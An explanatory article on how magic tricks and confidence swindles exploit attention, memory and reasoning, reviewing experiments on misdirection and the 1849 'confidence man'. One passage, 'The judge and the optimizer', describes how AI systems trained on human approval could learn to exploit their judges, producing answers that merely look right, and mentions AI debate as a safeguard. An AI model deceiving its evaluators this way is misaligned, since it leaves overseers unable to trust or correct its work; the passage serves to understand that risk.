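# Magic, misdirection and confidence tricks as exploits of human judgment

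## What conjurors and confidence men have in common

Conjuring is the performance of seemingly impossible events by concealed means, for an audience that has come to enjoy them. A confidence trick is a fraud in which the swindler wins the victim's trust and then uses it to take money or property. Both trades are old. Rensink and Kuhn (2015), in *A framework for using magic to study the mind*, count magic among the oldest performing arts. The journalist Amy Reading, who wrote a history of the American swindle, traces swindlers back to early modern Europe in The Christian Science Monitor's *A victim turns the tables on con men*. Practitioners of either trade can make a careful person believe something false, and can do so repeatedly with different people. Psychologists have studied how conjurors do this for well over a century.

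The French drop, a coin vanish that most close-up magicians learn early, takes about three seconds. The magician holds a coin between the thumb and fingers of one hand, with both hands open to show that they hold nothing else. The second hand approaches, thumb and index finger ready to grip, and its fingers pass in front of the coin. Behind those fingers, the first hand lets the coin fall into its own palm. The second hand closes on nothing and moves away as if it carried the coin. A moment later the magician opens the second hand to show that it is empty.

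The *effect* is what the audience believes happened, such as a coin passing from one hand to the other and then vanishing. The *method* is what the magician actually did, which in this case was to keep the coin in the first hand. Rensink and Kuhn point out that several methods can usually produce any one effect, and that one method can serve several effects. In *Problems with the mapping of magic tricks*, Lamont (2015) describes a magician who pulls a spectator's chosen card from his pocket. The effect is that the card travelled if he announces that it is now in his pocket, but it is a prediction if he announces that he foresaw the choice. Hundreds of methods could produce either effect, so a spectator who rules out one of them has learned very little.

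The French drop is also a simple example of an *exploit*, a repeatable procedure that leads a normally reliable judgment to a chosen error. People often pass things from hand to hand, and a hand that closes around an object and moves away nearly always holds it. Garcia-Pelegrin, Wilkins and Clayton (2022), in *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects*, attribute the power of such sleights to this experience. Viewers assume the transfer happened, although its crucial part is out of sight, and the magician uses a case where this usually sound assumption is wrong.

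How often a sleight fools people depends on who performs it and how. Phillips, Natter and Egan (2015), in *Magically deceptive biological motion*, filmed a magician with more than ten years' practice at the French drop, a false transfer of a coin from one hand to the other, and a novice with one week's. Each performed both the false transfer and a real one. The experimenters removed the sound and showed only the chest, arms and hands, so that no remark or glance could help the deception. Thirteen students then said which hand held the coin. They were right 74.2% of the time with the novice and 55.9% with the expert, which is not much better than guessing.

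Two performers and thirteen viewers are a small sample for a general figure, and other stagings have given different results. The 165 non-magicians in Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues' study picked the wrong hand significantly more often than the right one. *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, by contrast, reports experiments in which only 21% of viewers thought the coin was in the empty hand. The magician in those experiments deliberately held his hands in a way that would raise doubt, with the palm of the hand that kept the coin facing up.

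### Misdirection

Magicians use the word *misdirection* for whatever protects the method of a trick. Older writers on magic often meant by it the deflection of attention, and most people still picture a magician looking left while doing the work on the right. Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues (2014), in *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection*, find this too narrow, because a spectator can see a secret action and still forget it or mistake its purpose. They define misdirection more broadly as anything that keeps an observer from noticing or working out the method. They admit that there is no consensus on the definition, and that theirs is so broad it risks including all of magic.

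Misdirection can also lead people to believe they saw something that wasn't there. Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies (2016), in *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick*, showed 420 people a series of silent videos in which a magician handled a single object, such as a red ball or a silver coin. In the last video, he mimed taking something from a cup and making it disappear. There was never an object, but 32% of the viewers reported seeing one.

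Kuhn and colleagues sort the techniques by the mental process they act on. To discover a method, a spectator has to perceive the secret action, remember it, and reason correctly from it, so the magician needs only one of those steps to fail.

Perceptual misdirection keeps the spectator from perceiving the action. Much of it works through attention, which experimenters have measured closely, but some of it physically blocks the view. A magician who turns sideways, for example, hides the hand going into his pocket however hard the spectator is looking. Memory misdirection lets the spectator see the action, then distorts the memory of it. While recapping the trick, the magician might say that the spectator shuffled the cards, when in fact the magician did. A spectator who accepts this loses the detail that would have exposed the method.

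Reasoning misdirection can fool people even when they perceive and remember a trick accurately. For example, a magician prepares a separate prediction for each number from one to four, asks a spectator to choose a number, and reveals only the matching prediction. The spectator may recall every visible step correctly and still be fooled by assuming that the trick had only one possible ending.

Lamont objects that this scheme is another way of arranging fuzzy concepts, no more natural than the many lists of tricks drawn up since the sixteenth century. The French drop supports his objection to some extent. Kuhn and colleagues classify it under reasoning, as a feigned action, but they treat the naturalness of the gesture, on which the sleight depends, as a matter of attention. They do allow for such combinations. The division still seems worth keeping in practice because the three failures call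 for different remedies. Watching more closely may help someone catch a movement they missed, but it will not correct a false belief about how many endings a trick has.

### The original "confidence man"

Fraud exploits the same faculties as stage magic. In the spring and early summer of 1849, a man of genteel appearance stopped strangers in the streets of New York. According to the New-York Herald's *Arrest of the Confidence Man* of July 8, he would talk with them for a while and then ask whether they had enough confidence in him to trust him with their watches until the next day. Some did, including Thomas McDonald of Madison Street, who handed over a gold lever watch worth $110 on May 12. Eight weeks later McDonald ran into the same man on Liberty Street and called an officer, who had to tie the man's hands to get him to the police office. There somebody recognized him as William Thompson,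 an old offender.

According to the New-York Herald, the stranger handed over his watch because he took Thompson for an acquaintance he could not quite place, and he thought Thompson was joking when he walked off with it. Reading adds politeness as a motive, since the meeting looked so much like one between people who knew each other that a puzzled man would rather give up his watch than call the situation strange. *Destroyer of Confidence* (Seybold, 2018), a history of how the newspaper used the phrase, describes a different approach. Thompson talked about people's lack of confidence in one another, waited for his companion to defend them, and then asked for the watch as a demonstration. The first version relies on a reluctance to be rude, and the second on a wish to live up to one's own words. Both habits usually serve people well, as does the assumption about closing hands.

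The *mark* is the intended victim of a confidence trick. Seybold lists the word among the slang of deception that the newspaper first used in its crime pages and then in its coverage of politics and commerce. Its editor, James Gordon Bennett, did the same with "confidence man", and wrote that Wall Street speculators did what Thompson did on a larger scale. He did more than anyone to spread the phrase, though his paper may not have been the first to print it. Popik's *Confidence Man* reproduces an Oxford English Dictionary quotation from a New Orleans newspaper of June 21, 1849, more than two weeks before the report of the arrest.

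Thompson's reputation seems to have outgrown his skill. Jean Braucher and Barak Orbach, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Braucher & Orbach Article on Scamming*, conclude from the record that he was a clumsy thief whom later writers took for a genius. (They call him Samuel; he went by many names.) They define scamming as the exploitation of predictable imperfect decisions for profit, which is close to the definition of an exploit but adds a financial motive. The decisions must be predictable, but the procedure need not be subtle or work on most people. The Herald's report did not count the strangers who refused to give him their watches, and a thief who asks enough people can make a living even if most refuse.

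### Where magic and fraud differ

People at a magic show have agreed to be fooled and would be disappointed if the magician failed, whereas McDonald agreed only to lend a watch. This difference in consent changes the effect each deceiver needs. A magician wants the audience to know it has seen something impossible, and hides only how the trick works. A swindler has to hide that there is a trick at all. Reading told The Christian Science Monitor that in the elaborate cons of the early twentieth century, the proposition had to seem rational or plausible.

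A theatre audience knows it will be deceived, so in one respect a magician has a harder task than a confidence man. The students who watched Phillips and colleagues' clips could tell from the answers in the first round that some of the transfers were false. They tended to assume deception, more so with the expert than with the novice, but their judgments of the expert's transfers were still close to guessing. They did no better in the second round, after 68 clips with the answer shown each time.

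Suspicion also caused mistakes. In Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues' study, magicians with five or more years of practice saw through the French drop. But when the performer really passed the coin behind the same covering fingers, their answers were no better than chance, while laypeople mostly got it right. Years of practice had apparently taught the magicians to expect trickery in any ambiguous movement. Thompson's victims assumed good faith, so he had no suspicion to overcome until he asked for the watch.

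The stakes also differ. A student who names the wrong hand loses nothing, whereas McDonald lost his watch and the Texas rancher at the centre of Reading's book lost heavily to a gang of swindlers in 1919. People with money at risk may well check harder, so error rates from magic experiments do not carry over directly to fraud. But a painful loss can also help the swindler afterwards. Reading describes rich victims who kept quiet out of humiliation, and out of fear of the law, because many of the schemes had invited them to help cheat somebody else. A successful con may therefore never come to light, unlike a failed magic trick, which is public at once.

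A magician's contact with a spectator usually lasts minutes, and in the French drop the hands overlap for about nine tenths of a second. Thompson's swindle took one conversation. By the rancher's day, the swindle had grown, in Reading's comparison, from a one-act play to a three-act play with a script, sets and actors. A *long con* builds trust over days, weeks or months before the main theft. Reading's account suggests that the extra time often works against the mark, because the more involved he becomes, the fewer chances he has to speak up and ask questions, even though he can sleep on the matter or ask a friend, as a spectator in the middle of a trick cannot. Some magicians also extend the contact by secretly gathering information about audience members before the show, relying on the belief that a trick begins when the performer says it does.

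### The judge and the optimizer

In each of these cases, the deceiver tries to control someone's judgment about something, such as where the coin is or whether this agreeable man will return the watch. The person making the judgment is the *judge*, a role that also includes investors, auditors and anyone else whose opinion a deceiver tries to control. The deceiver can be thought of as an *optimizer*, meaning any process that tries variants, measures success and keeps what works. For example, a magician drops lines that get no reaction, and a swindler drops openings that fail to persuade people to hand over their watches. Neither has to know why the remaining versions work. Kuhn and colleagues note that performing magic does not necessarily require a deep understanding of why misdirection works, and that most magicians simply want to improve their performance.

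Researchers in artificial intelligence care about this because people train and check AI systems by judging their outputs. In one common form of training, people compare or grade a system's answers, and the training process makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. The process therefore optimizes for the judges' approval, which matches quality only when the judges can tell good work from bad. Otherwise, an answer that merely looks right is rewarded as much as one that is right, and training can strengthen whatever produced the mistaken approval. A system could learn to exploit its judges this way without anyone intending it, and a more capable system could find exploits that no human deceiver has tried, in work that people are less able to check. One proposed safeguard is *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, usually a person.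 Its advocates hope that each system, trained to win, will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed alone.

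## How tricks defeat attention and perception

People can judge only from the evidence they notice, and magicians can stop them noticing things that happen in plain sight. For about twenty years, psychologists have staged or filmed tricks to measure how often this succeeds and where viewers look meanwhile. De Lucas and Duñabeitia (2026), in *Magic and cognition*, reviewed 55 empirical studies of magic, the earliest from 1995. They rate the 17 studies of attention and misdirection as the best supported part of the field, because several laboratories reached the same central finding with different tricks. However, they have substantial concerns about the methods of five of the 17, more than in any other part. Samples are small throughout, with a median of 50 participants per study.

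### The vanishing lighter and cigarette

In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Gustav Kuhn performed a trick live while an eye tracker recorded where each viewer looked. He made a lighter and then a cigarette disappear by dropping them into his lap. Nothing hid the falling objects, so a viewer who missed them had failed to notice something visible.

*Misdirection* (Kuhn and Martinez, 2012) describes the routine second by second. The magician takes a cigarette from a packet, puts it in his mouth the wrong way round and, at seven seconds, pretends to light it. The flame attracts attention. A second later he and the viewer notice the mistake, which raises interest in the cigarette. While he turns it round and keeps his eyes on it, he lowers the hand holding the lighter to the tabletop and lets the lighter drop. At eleven seconds he snaps his fingers and waves that hand to show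 that the lighter has gone. At the same moment, he drops the cigarette from his other hand, 15 centimetres above the table.

The white cigarette stands out against the magician's dark shirt. But the viewer has just been surprised, and the magician is looking at his empty hand and turning towards it as it moves and makes a noise. The disappearance of the lighter, which seems to be the whole trick, covers the disappearance of the cigarette.

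*Blinded by magic* (Barnhart and Goldinger, 2014) reports that only two of the 20 viewers saw the cigarette fall. Those who saw it and those who missed it were looking at much the same places at the time, usually the hand that had held the lighter. When Kuhn repeated the trick, all 20 saw the drop, though only four moved their eyes to the cigarette as it fell and the other 16 were looking somewhere else.

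Kuhn, Tatler and colleagues (2008), in *Misdirection in magic*, then used a film of the trick. Barnhart, Costela and colleagues (2019), in *Microsaccades reflect the dynamics of misdirected attention in magic*, report that 43% of viewers missed the cigarette drop on film, compared with 90% at the live performance. Part of the gap may be because the filmed cigarette was in view for longer, an average of 240 milliseconds instead of 140. The magician's presence in the room may also have contributed, but comparing these two experiments cannot separate the two causes.

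The 2008 experiment also gave some viewers information about the nature of the trick beforehand. These viewers detected the drop significantly more often and looked closer to where it happened, so they had probably been watching for it. A vaguer warning seems to leave people's viewing habits unchanged, since it doesn't tell them where to look. In *Don't look now*, Tatler and Kuhn had people watch a live trick twice, after telling half of them to expect a trick. Even the viewers who had been warned followed the magician's gaze.

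### Looking and attending

*Covert attention* is attention directed to a place or feature without moving the eyes. A person can stare straight ahead while attending to something at the side, as Jarrett (2008) explains in *Magic trick reveals gaze direction and attention are not always linked*, an account of the film experiment. Kuhn and colleagues found that viewers whose eyes were nearer the cigarette were no more likely to see it, so gaze did not decide who saw it. Jarrett adds that blinks and eye movements during the drop made no difference either.

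After the drop, viewers who had seen it moved their eyes to the hand that had held the cigarette sooner than those who had missed it. Attention usually moves to a place shortly before the eyes do, so an early glance suggests that attention had already reached the cigarette when it fell. Several of these viewers looked at the magician's face first and still reached the hand before the others. The experimenters concluded that attention can be two or more eye movements ahead of the gaze. However, the glances are weaker evidence than the gaze positions during the drop, because people who see an object fall have a reason to look where it fell.

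All of this depends on viewers' own reports, and a person who has worked out the method might claim to have seen it. Kuhn and Findlay (2010), in *Misdirection, attention and awareness*, tested for this with a simpler trick in which only a lighter disappears. They digitally removed the falling lighter from a second version of the film. According to Barnhart and Goldinger, nobody who watched that version reported seeing how the lighter vanished, although 40% guessed correctly when asked to guess. People evidently kept what they had seen apart from what they suspected. Oddly, none of the viewers who missed the drop in the original film guessed it, though they had in effect watched the same thing. Perhaps the people most likely to suspect a drop had kept track of the lighter and seen it fall.

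People can be wrong about where they were looking. Ortega and colleagues showed viewers four tricks in an experiment that De Lucas and Duñabeitia include in their review. Viewers who detected a method believed they had looked at the critical spot more often than those who missed it, but eye tracking showed that most detections came from peripheral vision.

Failures like these resemble *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice a visible event because attention is engaged elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, people counting basketball passes miss somebody in a gorilla suit who stays on screen for five seconds. Memmert (2010), in *The gap between inattentional blindness and attentional misdirection*, objected to the comparison, partly because the magic experiments lacked a proper control in which viewers give the event their full attention. Kuhn and Martinez think the two are alike,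 except that people counting passes have an explicit task, while a magician's viewers have none and don't realize that anybody has directed their attention. That unawareness makes misdirection more useful to a deceiver than plain distraction, because people who know they were distracted have a reason to ask what they missed.

### The coin between the napkins

The eyes need at least 150 milliseconds to prepare and make a movement. A cigarette in view for 140 milliseconds is gone before anyone can look at it, so it is not very surprising that gaze failed to predict detection. Barnhart and Goldinger therefore wanted a longer event and a measure that did not rely on what people said they saw.

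In a filmed trick, Barnhart puts a half-dollar on a dark mat, covers it with a napkin, and lays a second napkin on the other side. He shows the inside of a paper cup to the camera, and as he does, a hidden string pulls the coin across the open mat to the second napkin in about 550 milliseconds. He then places the cup upside down on the first napkin and covers the second with another cup. The film stops before the coin is revealed, and viewers say where it is. A viewer who missed the move takes this for an easy memory question and names the first napkin.

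Of the 33 students who saw this film straight away, 18 (55%) missed the moving coin. Another 34 students first watched three films in which the coin stayed put, and answered the same question after each. Only six of them (18%) missed the coin when it moved. Magicians would have predicted the reverse, because they advise performing an honest action several times before the deceptive version.

Barnhart and Goldinger explain the difference with *perceptual load* theory, which holds that people are more likely to notice something unexpected when their main task is undemanding. Students who saw only one film had to take in everything because they did not know what they would be asked. After three rounds, the others knew that only the coin mattered and had attention to spare. Barnhart and Goldinger concede that these students may also have lost interest in the cup. In either case, harmless repetition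 made people better at spotting the exception, but it could well have made them worse if it had taught them to ignore the coin.

With the longer event, where viewers looked predicted to some extent whether they saw the coin. Those who missed it directed over 60% of their fixations (the pauses between eye movements) to the cup, compared with about 35% among those who saw it. But even those who saw it directed only 13% to 22% of their fixations to the space the coin crossed, and halfway through the slide they were not looking reliably closer to the coin than those who missed it.

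Barnhart and colleagues later reused the films with 61 students and told them the coin might move. These students also had to memorize coloured dots that appeared over the cup at the critical moment, and about half had to keep their eyes fixed on that spot. The students named the coin's final position correctly on 94% of trials, with no reliable difference between those who could move their eyes and those who could not. Five practice rounds and feedback on every answer must have helped. Still, people who knew what to watch for could follow the coin without looking at it, which is hard to explain without covert attention. The experimenters also tracked *microsaccades*, the tiny eye movements people make while holding their gaze still, and found that the direction of these movements reflected where covert attention was.

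### Cups, balls and a sideways glance

Kuhn's cigarette routine combined surprise, movement, sound and the magician's gaze, so it could not show which of them fooled people. *You look where I look!* (Kuhn, Tatler and Cole, 2009) partly separated their effects. According to *Magic and Misdirection* (Hergovich and Oberfichtner, 2016), the magician in that experiment made a distracting arm movement while dropping a lighter, and either turned his head with the arm or kept looking at the lighter. Turning his head fooled more viewers and drew their eyes away from the drop. The arm moved in both versions, so the experiment did not show that gaze alone would work.

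Hergovich and Oberfichtner designed a cups-and-balls routine to test this. They filmed five versions of the 37-second trick and showed each to 24 people, all students or staff of the University of Vienna, for a total of 120. In the film, Oberfichtner sits behind two upturned cups, lifts one and puts a large green ball inside without trying to hide it. The ball is fully visible for 100 to 134 milliseconds. At the end he lifts the cups to reveal it. Viewers explain in their own words how the ball got there, then watch the same film again. The versions differ only in what else happens while he loads the ball.

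| While loading the green ball | Viewers fooled, first viewing (of 24) | Viewers fooled, second viewing (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| The magician looks at the middle of the table (control) | 1 | 0 |
| He looks up into the camera | 13 | 1 |
| A red ball appears where the cup stood | 13 | 4 |
| He turns and stares at that spot, which is empty | 9 | 3 |
| The red ball appears and he stares at it | 16 | 7 |

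Each of the four techniques fooled significantly more people than the control. A stare at a bare patch of table fooled people without any other distraction. The differences among the techniques were not significant, so their ranking could be due to chance.

The eye-contact version gives some of the clearest evidence for covert attention. Its viewers spent only slightly less time than the control group looking at the area where the ball went into the cup, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet 13 of them were fooled, compared with one in the control group. Gaze still mattered across the whole sample, as fooled viewers spent 484 milliseconds of the critical second looking at the area of the trick, while the others spent 754.

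The percentages are a poor guide to how often a polished routine would succeed, because Hergovich and Oberfichtner adjusted the trick in advance until they expected roughly half of viewers to catch it. The percentages may also undercount the people who missed the ball. Of the 68 viewers who gave the right explanation after the first film, 23 said that they had only suspected it. If all 23 were guessing, 75 of the 120 viewers missed the loading, but some of the 23 later said that they had seen the ball and had taken the question for another trick.

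### Changes and blinks

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a change in a scene, often because something masks the moment it happens. *The role of audience participation and task relevance on change detection* (Smith, 2015) describes a card trick in which a magician switched a blue-backed deck for a red-backed one in full sight without viewers noticing. The experimenters tried to draw people's eyes back to the cards with cues such as a flashing ring. A few viewers looked at the backs as they changed colour, but nobody identified the change.

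In another experiment Smith describes, viewers tried to guess whether a coin would land heads or tails. Although they were looking straight at the coin, they didn't notice the magician swap it for a different one during a brief pass of the hand. To make their guess, they needed to track which side was up, not the coin's value. Misdirection can therefore draw attention away from one feature of an object while viewers still attend to the object itself.

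Smith tested this idea with an online card game. Participants dragged six cards onto piles with the mouse, or watched what they believed was another person doing so and checked for mistakes. In half the rounds, a card changed suit and colour as it moved, for example from the jack of diamonds to the jack of spades. Smith had told everybody that cards might change and asked them to report any change at once. When the rule was to move the cards from left to right, so that colour was irrelevant, participants caught 47% of the changes when they moved the cards themselves and 72% when they only watched. When the rule was to sort by colour, those who moved the cards caught about 75%.

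Magicians like to have volunteers help with tricks, and Smith's result suggests that doing the task can itself make a volunteer worse at noticing whatever it does not require. A volunteer who holds the cards may still feel better placed than anyone to catch the magician. The evidence is modest. Smith analysed 42 participants, only 14 of whom had the left-to-right rule, and did not record eye movements. The difference between doing and watching was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the differences between the sorting rules were not.

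Attention also varies from moment to moment. In an experiment by Wiseman and Nakano, viewers of a magic trick tended to blink at the same times, mostly around the magician's secret actions rather than the seemingly impossible effects. De Lucas and Duñabeitia take the blinks as a sign that attention relaxes at those moments, and suggest that magicians may have benefited from this without knowing it. Blinks also block the view, but that may matter less, since blinks during the drop in the cigarette film did not affect whether people saw it.

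### When the magician's face and words make no difference

Not every cue that magicians value has helped in the laboratory. Cui and colleagues (2011) showed people 100 films in which a magician tossed a coin from one hand to the other or only pretended to. In half of the films, a black rectangle covered his face and shoulders. Viewers reported more tosses when his face was covered, the opposite of what we would expect if his face contributed to the illusion.

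Hergovich and Oberfichtner doubt that this tells us much about social cues. A black rectangle filling about a sixth of the picture replaced the magician's head, which could not happen on a stage, where a performer can look away instead. The magician also made eye contact at the moment of the toss, but a magician who wants people to see a coin fly would follow its supposed path with his eyes. Eye contact draws attention from the hands, which helps to hide a real event but may make a false one less convincing. The sleight was also so good that it may have left little room for social cues to strengthen the illusion.

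The same objections apply to another negative result, which concerns a cups-and-balls routine popularized by the entertainers Penn and Teller. Covering the performer's face made no difference to that trick, but he was using a falling ball, not his face, to misdirect the audience.

Experiments on patter, the talk that accompanies a trick, have had mixed results. In one of the latest experiments reviewed by De Lucas and Duñabeitia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the Three-Card Monte, in which the magician moves three cards about and the viewer tries to keep track of one. A clearly visible mark identified one of the cards. People were equally likely to notice the mark whether the magician's story fitted the movements, contradicted them or was absent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that talk adds nothing when the handling is already good enough. However, Kuhn and Martinez describe experiments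 in which a question from the magician kept people from noticing an obvious change in the colour of a deck. The results may differ because a question calls for an answer, whereas viewers can ignore a story.

The positive and negative findings are compatible if a social cue works only when it fits the action it is meant to cover, which is how De Lucas and Duñabeitia interpret them. Experiments support magicians' general belief in the power of gaze, but that belief does not predict which tricks will benefit from it.

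### Seeing what never happened

In the vanishing ball illusion, viewers report an event that did not occur, whereas in the tricks so far they missed a real one. The magician throws a ball into the air and catches it a couple of times, then repeats the throwing motion but keeps the ball in his hand. Most viewers say they saw the ball leave the hand, and many see it vanish in mid-air. Triplett described the illusion in 1900. In 2006, Kuhn and Land found that it was stronger when the magician followed the imaginary ball with his eyes and head than when he looked at the hand holding the real one.

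De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that Kuhn and Rensink (2016) obtained the illusion without first showing a real throw to build up an expectation of another. Viewers' long experience of how thrown objects move was apparently enough. Their eye movements also failed to match what they consciously saw, so the illusion may affect eye movements less than conscious perception.

Begey and colleagues (2023) replaced the ball with a coin and found that more people saw the coin rise and disappear when they heard a sound during the false throw. A sound that suited a throw fooled more people than one that didn't, but it didn't make the experience more intense for people who were fooled anyway.

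In 2010, Kuhn and colleagues found that autistic participants were significantly more susceptible to the illusion than non-autistic participants, even though one might expect people who respond less to social cues to resist it. Both groups paid similar attention to the magician's face, but the autistic participants were slower to move their eyes to it and less likely to be looking at the ball at the critical moment. Differences in the timing of eye movements seem to explain the result better than differences in interest in the face.

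In the phantom vanish, the magician doesn't even use a ball and only mimes holding an object, yet some viewers reported seeing one. Most of the phantom objects matched those in the preceding films, so viewers had apparently filled in what they expected from the pattern. Because the films were silent, the magician could not have suggested an object verbally, but the experimenter's question could have. Barnhart and Goldinger recall that when Mack and Rock, who did much of the early work on inattentional blindness, asked people whether they had seen anything extra in a display, people often said yes when there had been nothing extra. Some of the phantom reports may have the same origin.

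Other tricks rely on *amodal completion*, in which the visual system automatically fills in the hidden parts of an object. A dog behind a picket fence looks like one dog, not a row of slices. Completion is nearly always right, but a magician can exploit it with an object such as a hollow shell that looks like a solid ball from the front.

The filling-in can affect how a viewer's body feels. In 2016, Ekroll and colleagues showed that the illusory completion of an object's unseen back can make a viewer's finger seem shorter, presumably because the completed object takes up the space where the finger is. The principle also seems to apply beyond vision. In 2024, Ekroll and colleagues adapted three tricks so that people could experience them without sight. In one, a magician seems to cut a rope in half but has cut only a small piece near one end. The non-visual versions seemed about as magical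 as the originals, which suggests that people were completing the rope in their imagination.

### Repeated and exposed tricks

Magicians have a rule against showing the same trick twice to the same audience, and the attention experiments support it. In the live cigarette trick, two of 20 viewers saw the drop on the first showing, and all 20 saw it on the second. Among Hergovich and Oberfichtner's viewers, the share fooled fell from 43% to 12.5%. During the second film, the viewers who had been fooled spent less time looking at the magician's face, even before he tried to misdirect them, and ended up dividing their gaze much like the others.

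Not everyone improved. Seven of the 24 people who saw the red ball and the stare together were fooled twice. In the coin experiment, Barnhart and Goldinger told students who had answered wrongly about their mistake, showed them the same film again and encouraged them to find the reason for it. Six of the 33 who had started with that film still did not see the coin move.

Repetition helps against these tricks because the evidence is in the scene, and a viewer who attends to the right place will see it. Repetition fails when the viewer already has all the evidence he can get. Practice brought no improvement with the French drop, for example, and viewers of the filmed coin tosses found it hard to learn to tell real tosses from false ones. With amodal completion, closer attention to the visible part of an object reveals nothing about the hidden part.

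A perception is *cognitively impenetrable* when knowledge does not change it. In the familiar drawings of two equal lines, for example, the lines still look unequal after one has measured them. According to De Lucas and Duñabeitia, Ekroll and colleagues found in *Never repeat the same trick twice—unless it is cognitively impenetrable* (2018) that tricks based on amodal completion are cognitively impenetrable, so the illusion can persist in a viewer who knows the method. Svalebjørg and colleagues (2020) reported something similar for the *illusion of absence*, a strong impression that a hidden space is empty. Discovering the secret did not significantly reduce viewers' ratings of how magical the trick was.

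Brain imaging supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Plikat and colleagues (2025) found that people who knew the method of a trick still showed neural signs of surprise when they watched it. An earlier experiment found no such signs in a professional magician. De Lucas and Duñabeitia suggest that his knowledge was deep and automatic, whereas the other viewers had only just learned the secret, but one magician is too few to settle the question.

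The evidence for resistance to knowledge is weaker than the evidence for covert attention. The review contains only eight studies of visual perception, and De Lucas and Duñabeitia have moderate concerns about the methods of seven. The two kinds of trick also overlap. The Penn and Teller routine works by attracting attention, but Hergovich and Oberfichtner note that the falling ball is so compelling that the trick keeps its appeal even for people who know exactly how it works.

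An illusion can persist after viewers learn how it works, even if it no longer fools their considered judgment. Viewers who know that a particular ball is a hollow shell can say so, but they have to set aside what they see, because it still looks solid. Knowing only that such shells exist does not help them pick one out from a row of solid balls, since all of them look the same from the front.

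## How tricks steer memory, reasoning and choice

A magician can show spectators every step of a trick and still fool them. They may misremember what they saw, settle on a wrong explanation, or believe they made a choice that the magician made for them. Researchers understand these failures less well than failures of attention, and many of the experiments come from one group around Gustav Kuhn at Goldsmiths, University of London.

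### False memories of tricks

In the Indian rope trick, a magician makes a long rope rise into the air and an assistant climbs it. Rensink and Kuhn consider it extremely unlikely that anybody ever performed the trick as witnesses describe it, and they attribute the descriptions to false memories. Lamont and the psychologist Richard Wiseman studied the eyewitness accounts and found that the more impressive ones tended to come from people who had seen the trick longer ago. Their memories may have grown more impressive over the years. The accounts cannot confirm this, however, because people with dull stories have little reason to tell them decades later.

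In 2005, Wiseman and Greening tested the effect of suggestion by showing people a film in which a performer seemed to bend a key with his mind and then put it on a table. Half of the viewers saw a version in which he suggested that the key was still bending, and they were more likely to report seeing it bend on the table. Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, in *The Magician’s Choice* (2021), add that people who reported this were also more likely than others to leave out of their accounts the suggestion, which might have made them doubt the memory.

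A magician's recap can also change the order in which spectators remember events. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) describes a trick in which a spectator picks a card and somebody then shuffles the deck. The magician later "reminds" her that the cards were shuffled and that she then chose one freely. Both events happened, so the recap sounds right even though he has reversed their order. A shuffle before the choice would have ruled out a prearranged deck, but the real one came too late to do so. The reversal works because spectators cannot remember a long sequence of actions precisely and had no reason to memorize this one.

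In the earliest study in De Lucas and Duñabeitia's review, people who did not believe in the paranormal remembered more of the details needed to detect the deception than believers did. Believers may have remembered less because they were watching for a miracle rather than a trick.

### Planted explanations

Magicians use the term *false solution* for any explanation of a trick other than the real method, and a performer may plant one on purpose. In *Magicians fix your mind* (Thomas and Didierjean, 2016), people chose one of six face-down cards, and the magician then showed that he had predicted it. The trick worked because all six cards were the same. Before the trick, some participants heard that the magician could influence their choice with his gestures.

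Participants who had heard this unlikely explanation were less likely to find the real one, that the cards were identical, than those who had simply watched the trick. Thomas and Didierjean then asked them whether they could think of another solution if theirs was wrong. According to De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 80% still failed. Thomas and Didierjean explain that people who already have an answer save effort by not searching for an alternative that might not exist. When the experimenters instead told participants explicitly that the gestures were not the explanation, most found the real one.

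Magicians expect a false solution to keep protecting the method even after the audience has seen that it is impossible. Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn tested this in *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?* (2018), using a more obvious explanation that they hinted at but didn't state. In their trick, the queen of clubs appears to travel from the top of the deck to the magician's back pocket, but a second queen of clubs is in the pocket from the start. The magician performed it live for 120 students, each of whom saw one of three versions.

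In one version he curled his left hand awkwardly, as if hiding the card, and reached into the pocket. Most viewers (82.5%) said he had carried the card there in his hand, and 12.5% thought of a duplicate. In another version he showed that the hand was empty before reaching into the pocket, and 87.5% thought of the duplicate. In the remaining version he curled his hand suspiciously, stopped, opened it to show it was empty, and then produced the queen.

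Of the 40 people who saw the combined version, 24 (60%) named the duplicate, compared with 35 of the 40 who had seen only the empty hand. Most people solved the trick, but the discredited idea still stopped some of them. Of those who missed the duplicate, only one still named the hand, ten said they did not know, and the rest gave vague answers such as misdirection. Thomas and colleagues suggest that these people gave up the idea itself but kept its assumption that there was only one queen, which must have travelled somehow.

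Thomas and colleagues think the false solution lasted longer than in the 2016 experiment because viewers had worked it out from the look of the magician's hand. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different tricks, so other differences between them could explain the result. In the 2018 experiment, the lead author also performed every version, knowing which answer he expected it to produce.

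Magicians disagree about how far to use this technique. *Too perfect to be good?* describes a long debate over whether a trick can be so flawless that the audience is left with only the correct explanation. The magician John Carney suggests offering spectators a plausible alternative.

In the *flushtration count*, viewers reach a wrong conclusion without the magician planting a theory. He appears to show that every card in a small packet looks the same. He turns his hand to display the bottom card, turns it back, and puts down the top card. He repeats this several times, so viewers keep seeing the same bottom card while he puts down cards they have never seen. To catch him, they would have to ask whether the card he displayed was the card he put down. It is easier to ask whether they saw a matching card each time he put one down, and they did.

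Psychologists call this *attribute substitution*, which means answering an easier question in place of a harder one without noticing the switch. Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn also tested this count, and it fooled most viewers even though they could have followed the sequence correctly.

### Influencing a choice

*Forcing* means steering a person to a predetermined choice or outcome that feels freely chosen. Pailhès and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A *decision force* makes a person more likely to pick one option. It can fail, so the magician needs a backup plan. An *outcome force* leaves the choice free but ensures that it doesn't affect the result.

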